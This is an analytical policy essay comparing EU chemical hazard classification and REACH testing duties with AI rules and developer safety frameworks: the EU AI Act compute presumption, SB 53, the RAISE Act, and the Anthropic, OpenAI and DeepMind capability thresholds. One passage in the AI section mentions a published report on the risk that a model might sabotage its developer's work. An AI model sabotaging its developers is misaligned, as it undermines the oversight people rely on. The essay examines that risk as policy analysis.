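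A suitable alternative must be safe, lower the overall risk, work about as well as the original and be feasible at a reasonable cost. The Commission must publish information about exemption requests so that others, such as a maker of a competing ingredient, can say whether a substitute exists. This should help identify substitutes, because the company requesting an exemption has little reason to look hard for them.

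The deal rejected the exemption for substances that are hazardous only when swallowed or inhaled. It kept one for plant extracts such as essential oils, which may naturally contain a CMR substance. The ban will apply to an extract only if the extract itself is classified as CMR. Otherwise, the Commission must ask the SCCS to assess the hazardous constituent, so the constituent's classification will trigger a procedure instead of a rebuttable ban.

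The phase-out periods start when the Commission amends the cosmetics annexes, which it must do within 15 months of the classification's entry into force. It may take 12 months longer if a company has requested an exemption for a Category 1 substance. If the Commission meets these deadlines, a product with such a substance could stay in shops for up to:

- 27 months after the classification enters into force if nobody requests an exemption (15 + 12)
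- 36 months if the SCCS finds the use unsafe (15 + 12 + 9)
- 63 months if the use is safe but an alternative exists (15 + 12 + 36)

*EU indgår aftale om sundhedsskadelige stoffer i kosmetik* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., puts the total at 30 months if no request is made, because it includes the 18 months that usually pass before a CMR ban takes effect.

A company that expects its exemption request to fail can still gain nine months by applying. Shortening the phase-out after a finding that a product is unsafe seems sensible, but the assessment adds more time than the shorter phase-out removes. The deal would also have given TPO more time on the market. By the same calculation, and with no exemption request, manufacturers could have supplied it until late October 2025 and shops could have sold it until late April 2026.

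Parliament approved the law on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). Ministers gave the final approval in November. The Brussels Times reports that the law is due to be published before the end of 2026 and will enter into force 20 days later, so the four conditions still applied in early December.

### The case for and against easier exemptions

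The Commission's case rests mainly on cost. It cites a finding that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and it expects the whole package to save the chemical industry at least €363 million a year. When an ingredient is banned, cosmetics companies have to reformulate, test and relabel their products, which is hardest for small firms. Industry also objects to bans that disregard exposure, because people receive very different doses of the same substance from a skin cream and from a factory process.

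Health and consumer groups opposed the changes. They argue that people use many cosmetics every day, often for years, and need not accept a carcinogen in any of them. Assessing ingredients one at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. Bans based on the category avoid long disputes about exposure and give companies an early reason to look for safer ingredients. The National Law Review's *The Chemicals Omnibus File and the Use of CMRs in Cosmetics* (2026) reported that some political groups and member states also opposed the changes very vocally.

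The exemption for substances that are hazardous only by swallowing or inhalation was the clearest test of these positions. The industry's argument is strong for a hand cream containing a substance that is hazardous only when inhaled, but much weaker for lipstick and toothpaste, which people can swallow, and hairspray, which they can inhale. The Commission recognised this and proposed that the SCCS examine such products if they raised a concern, but the products would have stayed on sale in the meantime. The Council and Parliament rejected the exemption, which kept the burden of proof on companies.

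Industry groups nevertheless welcomed the compromise, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal*. Piotr Müller, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it a win for competitiveness but said it could certainly have gone further.

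## Where the link between evidence and duty fails

A substance without data usually has no hazard category, so almost none of the duties that depend on one apply to it. A ban on Category 1B carcinogens, for example, does not protect anyone from a carcinogen that nobody has tested. Even with good data, the category gives little information about how potent a substance is or how much of it people encounter, and two assessors may put the same substance in different categories.

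### Testing duties under REACH

CLP can require new tests for physical hazards such as flammability, but not for health hazards. The duty to test for health hazards comes from REACH. Under its Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year without registering it. The health data the company must submit depend mainly on its yearly tonnage, and each higher tonnage band adds to the requirements of the lower ones.

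| Tonnes a year | Main health data added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | A mutation test in bacteria, tests for skin and eye damage and skin allergy, and a single-dose toxicity test |
| 10 to 100 | Mutation tests in mammalian cells, a 28-day animal study and a screening test for reproductive effects |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study and a study of effects on unborn young |
| 1,000 or more | A fuller reproductive study and, under further conditions, a two-year cancer study |

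Capeloa, Prieto and colleagues (2024) compare the rules for different kinds of chemical in *The usefulness of in vitro mechanistic information in regulatory dossiers*. Under REACH, a high-tonnage substance needs a cancer study only if people have long-term or widespread exposure to it and it is either a suspected mutagen or has caused abnormal tissue growth in a shorter study. A pesticide ingredient always needs cancer studies in two species. A weedkiller sold at 50 tonnes a year will therefore usually have better cancer data than a solvent sold at 900.

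The REACH conditions work best for carcinogens that cause mutations. RIVM estimates that 10% to 20% of known, probable or possible human carcinogens act in other ways. It concluded that REACH would not detect them, which is slightly too strong because abnormal growths in a 90-day study can also lead to a cancer study. RIVM also expected very few such carcinogens among newly registered substances.

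The strictest duties begin at Category 1B, but the standard data are rarely enough to put a substance there. *Does REACH provide sufficient information to regulate mutagenic and carcinogenic substances?* (Woutersen, Beekman and colleagues, 2019) compared the data REACH requires with the CLP criteria and with the studies that RAC had treated as key evidence. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH data insufficient to classify carcinogens and mutagens*, it found that the required data would not be enough to place a carcinogen or mutagen in 1B. National authorities can ask for further studies through a separate evaluation of the substance, but this takes years and a lot of staff time.

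### Gaps in the registered data

Some companies also fail to submit the data that REACH does require. When a registration arrives, ECHA checks that it is complete but does not judge the quality of the data. A study of possible reforms by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2020) started from evidence that a considerable share of dossiers did not meet the legal requirements.

ECHA examines the content of only some dossiers. By the end of 2024 it had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, including 34% of those for 100 tonnes or more a year (Bergeson & Campbell, *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*). A year later it had checked 16,100, or 23.5% (CIRS Group, *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*). ECHA is meeting its legal target, which rose from 5% to 20% in 2019 (JD Supra).

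These percentages include every check, whether or not the dossier passed. *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH*, a set of ECHA slides published by BfR, covers 1,780 dossiers checked over about ten years. Most failed on at least one point. But of the 1,442 cases that ECHA had closed, 1,235 (86%) ended with compliant information, which suggests that companies usually fill a gap once ECHA orders them to. In 2018 ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 checks (74%), according to the Food Packaging Forum. Many of those checks focused on substances of potential concern, so the failure rate among all dossiers may differ.

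The number of hazardous substances that have gone unidentified is much harder to estimate. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2022) covered endocrine disruptors and substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread through water. Authorities had confirmed 67 of these under REACH since 2008 and were assessing 1,113 more. ECHA estimated that at least 1,650 registered substances could have one of these properties, but called such estimates very uncertain. If the figure of 1,650 is about right, authorities had confirmed roughly 4% of these substances. The new CLP classes for these hazards are partly a response to this gap, because suppliers must now look for the hazards themselves.

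The problem has shrunk since then but persists. ECHA's latest five-year report found that dossiers had improved but many substances still awaited full evaluation, according to a notice on the EU Transition Pathways platform. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) adds that companies are still slow to update their registrations.

One remedy is to require more data at lower tonnages. Early critics of REACH wanted companies to submit at one tonne the data that the law requires at ten. The main objection is that the tests are expensive and use many animals. A standard two-year cancer study uses 400 rats or mice, with 50 of each sex in each of four groups. Capeloa and colleagues describe such studies as poorly reproducible. Tests on cells are quicker and cheaper, but the CLP criteria for a Category 1B carcinogen still rely mostly on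 animal studies. If the EU cut animal testing without changing the criteria, more carcinogens would stay in Category 2 or have no category.

### The incentive to stop at Category 2

A company has to hand over the relevant studies that it holds, but below 1,000 tonnes it can normally choose not to run a cancer study. Suppose it sells a Category 2 carcinogen. A new study costs €1 million. A positive result would move the substance to 1B and cost the company €20 million in lost sales. A negative result would give it an even chance of losing the classification, which would be worth €5 million. If p is the probability of a positive result, the company's expected gain in millions of euros is:

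(1 − p) × 0.5 × 5 − p × 20 − 1 = 1.5 − 22.5p

The figures are invented, but they show the direction of the incentive. The company gains from the study only if the probability of a positive result is below about 7%. It would therefore test the substances it has least reason to worry about and leave untested those a regulator would most want tested.

A smaller jump in duties between the two categories would help. If a move to 1B cost €5 million, the study would be worth paying for at any probability below 20%. Raising the cost of leaving the question open would help more. If staying in Category 2 without a new study cost the company €10 million, because shops could not sell the product until the data arrived, the limit would rise to about 51%.

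The effect of this incentive is unknown because nobody can count the studies that companies decided not to run. Companies have run few new cancer studies on industrial chemicals, and in about 15 years there was no measurable rise in the number of new carcinogens found among these chemicals. The tonnage conditions and the rule that companies may test on animals only as a last resort would each produce the same pattern even without this incentive. Some companies also have reasons to test, such as customers who avoid anything with a cancer warning.

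Category 2 does prompt further testing in one case. A suspected mutagen meets one of the conditions for a cancer study under REACH, but classification as a suspected carcinogen meets none of them. An analysis of REACH's first ten years, which included a manual review of about 350 classified substances, found that new data and action by authorities had affected classifications for reproductive toxicity more than those for cancer or mutations. REACH had strengthened the testing requirements for reproductive toxicity. Companies seem to test when the law requires a particular study, and much less because a substance is suspected of harm. Suspected carcinogens are therefore likely to stay in Category 2 unless an authority intervenes, as happened with formaldehyde.

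### The case against evidence-only categories

Some critics think the categories measure the wrong thing, so more testing would not satisfy them. *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* (Boobis, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) traces the approach to a 1970s belief that chemicals divide into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. On that view, if only a few chemicals caused cancer, regulators could find them and industry could replace them.

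Animal testing undermined this belief. Laboratories gave animals the highest dose they could tolerate, and about half of the chemicals tested increased tumours. Some did so only because the high dose injured tissue, and others only through a process that does not occur in people. CLP removes the classification from the second group, but it does not separate carcinogens that have a safe dose from those that do not.

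Boobis and colleagues' best-known example is that IARC puts processed meat and sulphur mustard, a chemical weapon, in the same group because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong. They argue that such groupings cause needless alarm, divert research money and push useful products off the market, sometimes in favour of less-studied substitutes. They also think that people stop respecting a top category when it has too many members. They would keep hazard identification only as a quick warning before a full risk assessment. One of the ten authors worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta and several others were consultants, but most of the argument rests on published data that anyone can check.

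They overstate two points. They note that about 60% of medicines tested in rodents caused tumours, and argue that a hazard classification would have kept these medicines off the market. That would be true only if medicines law banned drugs by hazard category, which it does not. They also say that EU pesticide law bars every Category 1 carcinogen, but it has exceptions, including one for negligible exposure.

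*The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk*, by the same ten authors, distinguishes schemes that give a yes-or-no answer, schemes that sort chemicals into bands by severity or potency, and risk assessments that calculate a safe dose for each chemical. CLP's carcinogen categories resemble bands, but the paper counts them as yes-or-no because they grade only certainty. It argues that having only two possible answers, one of which leads to a ban, encourages each side to collect evidence to support its own case. It proposes classifying carcinogens by the potency groups that the EU already uses to set specific concentration limits.

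### The defence of hazard identification

Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC replied in 2017, accusing Boobis and colleagues of confusing the scientific evaluation of hazards with the political process of managing risks, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques*. They called demanding a full risk assessment before acting on a carcinogen "a political stance, not a scientific one". Hazard identification is the first step of a risk assessment and does not replace the later ones. Loomis and colleagues also pointed out that studies of people, which the critics had largely left out, measure the effects of real exposures.

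Boobis and colleagues answered that IARC's categories had in practice encouraged authorities to go straight from identifying a hazard to restricting it. They accepted that the categories might be useful for poorly tested chemicals, but not for those with plenty of data. The Food Packaging Forum notes that they did not explain who should decide which chemicals have enough data.

IARC's reply is convincing for IARC, which cannot ban anything, but less so for the EU, where legislators have attached duties directly to the categories. The critics' complaint is really about those laws. It applies more to the REACH ban on sale to the public, which applies regardless of exposure, than to the cosmetics rules, whose exemptions depend on exposure. A legislator who accepted the critics' whole argument could keep the CLP categories as they are and add an exposure test to each automatic ban.

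Another defender, the environmental organisation ChemSec, argues in the Food Packaging Forum's *Hazard based management of chemicals* that opponents can postpone a decision by calling for more data, and that the result of a risk assessment depends on the data put into it. This objection is serious where companies supply most of the exposure data. *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances* argues that because the EU ignores potency when it identifies carcinogens, it should also ignore potency when it identifies endocrine disruptors. This argument persuades only readers who already think the carcinogen rules are right.

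*IARC Monographs*, a commentary by scientists from several disciplines, examines complaints that IARC's expert groups were biased or missed weaknesses in studies, and finds the complaints unconvincing. It argues that disagreement by individual scientists does not prove that the process has failed. But even a fair and competent panel could produce categories unsuitable as triggers for a ban.

The dispute continues. Schachtman (2026), in a monograph for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, criticises IARC's "probable" category for not describing a probability. IARC itself states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative meaning in its scheme.

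### Two carcinogens in Category 1B

Under CLP, the industrial solvent 1,4-dioxane is a Category 1B carcinogen, and so is N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a contaminant found in some foods, rubber and medicines. The Carcinogenic Potency Database, which collects results from animal studies, compares carcinogens by their TD50, the daily dose that would cause tumours in half of the animals that would otherwise have remained tumour-free.

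| Substance | TD50 in rats (mg/kg a day) | TD50 in mice (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| NDMA | 0.096 | 0.19 |
| 1,4-dioxane | 267 | 204 |

By this measure, NDMA is about 2,800 times as potent as 1,4-dioxane in rats and about 1,100 times as potent in mice. The exact ratio is uncertain, and nobody knows what it is in people. The two substances nevertheless have the same signal word and hazard statement, and an employer must try to replace either of them. The specific concentration limit for NDMA is 100 times lower than the generic limit that applies to 1,4-dioxane, but using the rat figures, a mixture at the NDMA limit still has about 28 times the carcinogenic potency of one at the 1,4-dioxane limit.

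The comparison supports Boobis and colleagues on priorities. A factory that used equal amounts of both substances, with the same exposure, and could afford to replace only one this year should start with NDMA, but the category does not indicate that. But 1,4-dioxane may still need control. Based on the rat figures, a worker who took in 280 mg of it would face about the same hazard as one who took in 0.1 mg of NDMA, and people handle far more of a solvent like 1,4-dioxane than of a contaminant like NDMA. Ranking by potency alone could therefore be as misleading as ranking by evidence alone.

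*A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* proposes sorting substances into three bands by potency and by how they cause tumours. The bands would help set priorities, but if they replaced the present categories, labels would no longer show how strong the evidence is. Giving both an evidence grade and a potency band would keep that information, but it would complicate labels and give companies and authorities one more thing to dispute.

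### How often assessors disagree

In the titanium dioxide and formaldehyde cases, a national authority and RAC read the same dossier differently, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens. The *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* provides a better measure, using medicines. Companies and drug regulators sorted 45 cases by how likely the drug was to cause cancer, before they had the results of a two-year rat study.

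| Assessment | Companies | Regulators | Unanimous among regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely to cause tumours in humans | 3 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uncertain for humans | 11 | 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Highly likely not to cause tumours in humans | 31 | 24 | 12 of 24 |

The regulators were unanimous in 28 of the 45 cases, or 62%. They agreed much more often that a drug's effect was uncertain than that it was harmless. In seven of the 31 cases where the company considered the drug harmless in this respect, every regulator disagreed and wanted a rat study. Avoiding such a study saves a company years of work, so the disagreement matched the companies' interests. Regulators could agree more or less often about industrial chemicals, because drug companies supply more data, but these regulators did not have the rat study on which a carcinogen's category often depends.

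Narrower questions can produce almost complete agreement. The Cramer scheme sorts chemicals into three classes of expected toxicity using questions mostly about their molecular structure. According to *Evaluating the consistency of judgments derived through both in silico and expert*, an expert panel of the flavouring industry and a United Nations food committee disagreed on only four of 1,969 substances. Agreement with a third set of classifications, which came partly from software, was about 83%. It is easier to establish a molecule's structure than to decide whether a tumour rate is "unusual". However, fixed questions can also lead every assessor to the same wrong answer.

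Agencies with different schemes disagree more visibly. *Cancer and occupational exposure to pesticides* compares the conclusions of IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on pesticides that studies of people have linked to cancer. This table lists six of those pesticides.

| Pesticide | EPA | IARC |
|---|---|---|
| Lindane | Suggestive evidence, but not sufficient | Carcinogenic |
| DDT | Probable | Probable |
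| Malathion | Suggestive evidence, but not sufficient | Probable |
| Diazinon | Not likely | Probable |
| Glyphosate | Not likely | Probable |
| 2,4-D | Not classifiable | Possible |

The two agencies agree only on DDT. The table covers well-known disputed cases, so it does not show how often the agencies disagree in general. The agencies also do not always use the same data. For glyphosate, IARC's reviewers criticised the EU's food safety authority for relying on company studies that outsiders could not read, while Boobis and colleagues defended those studies as the ones the law requires.

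Two bodies can agree about the evidence and still describe it differently. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* shows that when there is sufficient evidence in animals but inadequate evidence in humans, IARC normally calls a substance "possibly carcinogenic", while CLP classifies it as a presumed human carcinogen (Category 1B). *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* counts 329 agents in IARC's "possibly carcinogenic" group, compared with 98 that are probably carcinogenic and 135 that are carcinogenic. Some of those 329 would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties.

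Better guidance could remove some of the disagreement within one scheme. Capeloa and colleagues studied 36 dossiers on a single liver mechanism, which accounts for about a quarter of the tumours that farm chemicals cause in rodents. No official test guideline explains how to prove such a mechanism, so each company chooses its own methods and RAC receives data that are hard to compare. An agreed minimum set of experiments would help both the companies and RAC. ECHA could also measure the remaining disagreement by giving some dossiers to two separate groups of experts.

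### Diverging notifications by suppliers

The European Commission's impact assessment gives two figures for disagreement among suppliers. In 2017, 59% of companies had multiple notified classifications for a single substance. In 2021, 78.4% of the 205,900 substances in ECHA's inventory had only one self-classification, which the Commission cites as a sign of improvement.

The two figures cannot show a trend, because the first counts companies and the second counts substances. A company that sells 100 chemicals falls within the 59% if just one of them is disputed. The 2021 figure leaves about 44,500 substances with more than one classification, and it may overstate agreement, because a substance that only one supplier has notified cannot have conflicting entries. Widely used substances have more suppliers and so more chances of conflict.

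Neither figure is specific to carcinogens, so a difference over eye irritation counts as much as one over cancer. Some differences are also legitimate, for example when one supplier's product contains a hazardous impurity. Still, the figures show that tens of thousands of substances could reach customers with different warnings depending on the supplier. Suppliers must now explain some of these differences to ECHA, which should make it easier to separate real disputes from errors.

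### Effects on substitution

The duties are intended to make companies gradually replace the most hazardous substances. The European Commission examined production figures in its *Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation (excluding REACH)* (2019) and concluded that this substitution had not yet happened "to any notable extent". EU output of CMR substances fell from about 40 million tonnes a year between 2004 and 2007 to about 33 million in 2016, but total chemical production also fell, and the CMR share stayed between 10% and 12%.

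The figures are only a rough guide, because the statistical categories changed when CLP came in and they leave out chemicals inside imported goods. The European Environment Agency's *Growth of the EU chemicals market for substances of different levels* partly avoids the problem of changing categories by applying the same list of harmonised classifications to every year, so that a new classification does not look like a rise in use. Tonnage is also a poor measure of exposure, because much of the CMR total consists of chemicals such as benzene and vinyl chloride, which factories turn into other products in closed equipment.

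Exposure can fall a lot without much change in total production. The Commission estimates that consumers' exposure to lead fell by 89% between 1990 and 2011, after governments restricted lead in petrol, paint and other products. The Commission also suggests that good control of exposure may even reduce the incentive to substitute. The lead measures targeted one substance with strong evidence from humans, so they are weak evidence of whether a hazard category changes behaviour by itself.

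Manufacturers may also replace a restricted substance with one that is later classified as hazardous too. Makers of till receipts used bisphenol A (BPA) to develop the print on heat-sensitive paper. The EU restricted BPA in this paper from January 2020 because of the risk to unborn children. By then, BPA was classified as a Category 1B reproductive toxicant. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a chemically similar substance that did not yet have a harmonised classification. In 2022 the EU put BPS in Category 1B for reproductive toxicity as well.

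The restriction on BPA followed a full risk assessment, so the hazard category alone did not cause the switch. But the case shows how missing data can distort the choice of a substitute. When manufacturers compared the two bisphenols, BPA was better studied and had the official warning, while the other could look safer partly because authorities had not finished examining it. Assessing both together would have made that mistake less likely.

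## How AI rules now treat uncertain capability findings

Laws on advanced AI mostly base duties on things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, rather than on how strong the evidence of a dangerous capability is. Developers themselves judge what their models can do, following their own voluntary policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all taken precautions on incomplete evidence.

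### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious, widespread harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The procedure, which the AI Act's *Recital 112* explains in outline, works as follows:

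1. The developer works out how much computing power the training will take. It usually knows this before training ends, because it has to reserve the computers in advance.
2. It notifies the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
3. It may argue in the notification that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
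4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the extra rules apply.

Those rules require the developer to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. The recital stresses early notice for models that the developer plans to release openly, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the model.

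A common approximation for the amount of computing is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to notify the AI Office regardless of what the model could do.

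### How this differs from Category 1B

The presumption resembles Category 1B (presumed human carcinogens) in that the authority can act without proving harm to people, and the company has to produce the evidence for an exception. The maker of a 1B carcinogen can show that the mechanism doesn't operate in humans, and an AI developer can show that its model has an unusual feature that makes it safe.

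The presumption in Category 1B rests mostly on animal experiments, while the AI Act's presumption rests on the computing power used to train the model and requires no experiment on the model itself. More computing power tends to go with greater ability, but it doesn't indicate whether the danger is help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or something else.

A closer parallel to training compute is tonnage under REACH, which largely determines how much test data a company must submit. Both are easy to measure and hard to dispute, and both help identify where testing is worthwhile. Chemical test results then lead to a hazard category, but the AI Act has no equivalent step. A developer must evaluate its model and reduce the risks it finds, but there is no official grade for how strong the evidence of each dangerous ability is.

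A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also goes out of date as algorithms improve. In an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ the year after. A model trained in the third year would be as dangerous as one trained in the first, but the presumption would not cover it. The Commission would have to designate it or lower the threshold.

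A related weakness of the legal definition is that its standard rises whenever the leading models improve, because "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that an ageing model no longer meets the standard, even though the model can do everything it could before. By contrast, a carcinogen keeps its hazard category when somebody discovers a worse carcinogen.

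### Triggers in California and New York

Two American state laws also use computing power, combined with revenue. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What brings a developer under the rules | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal; or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
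| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with further duties if annual revenue is over $500 million | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; larger firms must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| RAISE Act | Training compute, and annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

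The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. A start-up with little income could train a model above the California threshold and avoid the heavier duties. The state laws also determine only who has to report and publish, and create no presumption about the model that a developer could rebut.

SB 53 takes account of evidence about capabilities indirectly, through a framework that each large developer writes. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework, so the developer's definitions can become binding, which gives it a reason to write them loosely. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is similar. Developers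 that sign it agree to define risk tiers and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but they choose the tiers and the margin themselves.

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023. Their assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was written for the research organisation GovAI but gives their own views. They note that Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Its better-known policy remains voluntary.

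### Safeguards without a settled finding

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The policy's changelog shows that from October 2024 Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Without evidence of safety, it had to apply the stricter safeguards even if there was no proof that the model was dangerous.

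Anthropic applied that rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, ASL-3, because it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It concentrated on biological weapons because of the possible scale of harm. ASL-3 includes automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model.

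OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent reached this level, but treated it as High as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that level. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when it treated that model as High in cybersecurity.

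The system card explains that test scores may be too low, because a different prompt or further training could bring out abilities the testers missed. Scores may also be too high, because ChatGPT agent can browse the web and could look up an answer it was supposed to work out. When a test has few questions, the usual confidence intervals can make a result look more certain than it is.

OpenAI's decision produced the same safeguards as a confirmed finding would have. In that respect, "treated as High" and "High" are like Categories 1B and 1A. But CLP defines what puts a substance in 1B, whereas the card has no rule for how much evidence short of OpenAI's definition of High is enough to activate the safeguards.

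Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to an intermediate stage. It defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one, so that tests give warning before a model reaches the level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level but not the level itself. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company again took precautions.

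An alert threshold marks a lower score on a test, but it could easily be mistaken for a "suspected" grade. A low score may mean that the model is less capable, or that it is fully capable and the test failed to show it. The word "Warning" on chemical labels can cause the same confusion. To distinguish these cases, a company would have to report both how capable it thinks the model is and how sure it is of that estimate.

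### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Biology is its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, because a model may answer written questions about virology without being able to guide a novice through the practical work.

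A small calculation shows why a pass can be so uninformative. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that a new model could really help a novice to make a weapon. Every model with that ability passes the quick tests, but so do 80% of the models without it. After a pass, the probability is:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 35%

The test has barely changed the estimate, but a failing result would have reduced it to zero. These figures are invented, but they show how the same tests could reassure Anthropic about its early models and give it little information about later ones. The European Commission had a similar problem with screening tests when it rejected a "suspected" category for persistent chemicals.

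Harder tests are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, meaning one with real laboratory work, but still found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. A two-year rat study of a solvent does not have this problem, because the solvent does not change.

Late results still have some value. If a trial showed that an older model gave novices substantial help, its more capable successor could probably help them at least as much, and the developer would have good reason to keep strict safeguards. If the older model made no difference, the trial would not settle whether the successor could help. Slow trials can therefore confirm a suspicion more easily than they can rule it out, and a developer that waits for one before adding safeguards will usually have released another model by the time the results arrive.

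Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards despite the ambiguity, and reports that doing so was feasible at reasonable cost. But it could not persuade others, because its own uncertainty weakened the public case for action across the industry. A harmonised chemical classification avoids this difficulty because it also binds suppliers who find the evidence unconvincing.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

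Anthropic described its old policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have been very expensive, because it implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. For the highest levels they might never have been ready, since Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard of security "currently not possible".

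The burdensome consequences of crossing a threshold therefore gave the company a reason not to find that a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself cited this incentive as one justification for the rewrite, because it could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Chemical companies have a similar reason to avoid a study that might move a product from Category 2 to 1B. An AI developer has even more room to avoid an unwelcome finding, because it also interprets the results and can rewrite the threshold.

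On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks at the old threshold. Anthropic has given other reasons for the rewrite, and the timing is not evidence of bad faith. But nobody outside the company could stop it from changing the criteria just as they became difficult to satisfy.

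Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold commits the company to much less than before. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. It argues that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. It kept the ASL-3 protections and added regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models.

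Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but later became more positive. They worry that dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Still, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep, and they point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar safeguards.

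That conclusion is reasonable if the only choice is between an empty promise and an honest report. Lowering the consequences makes an honest declaration easier to make, but the declaration then protects people less. Chemical law deals with the incentive to avoid an honest declaration differently, at least for harmonised classifications, by giving the decision to someone who does not bear its consequences.

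The new policy still imposes some burdens. If a model passes the threshold for automated AI research and the public Risk Report has significant redactions, Anthropic must obtain an outside review. Anthropic can still justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report.

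The policy has changed often. The table lists the changes that affect thresholds or the evidence for them.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Requires a case that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold into two levels |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied pause, sets a single AI research threshold and adds Risk Reports |
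| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that this threshold measures progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again and requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

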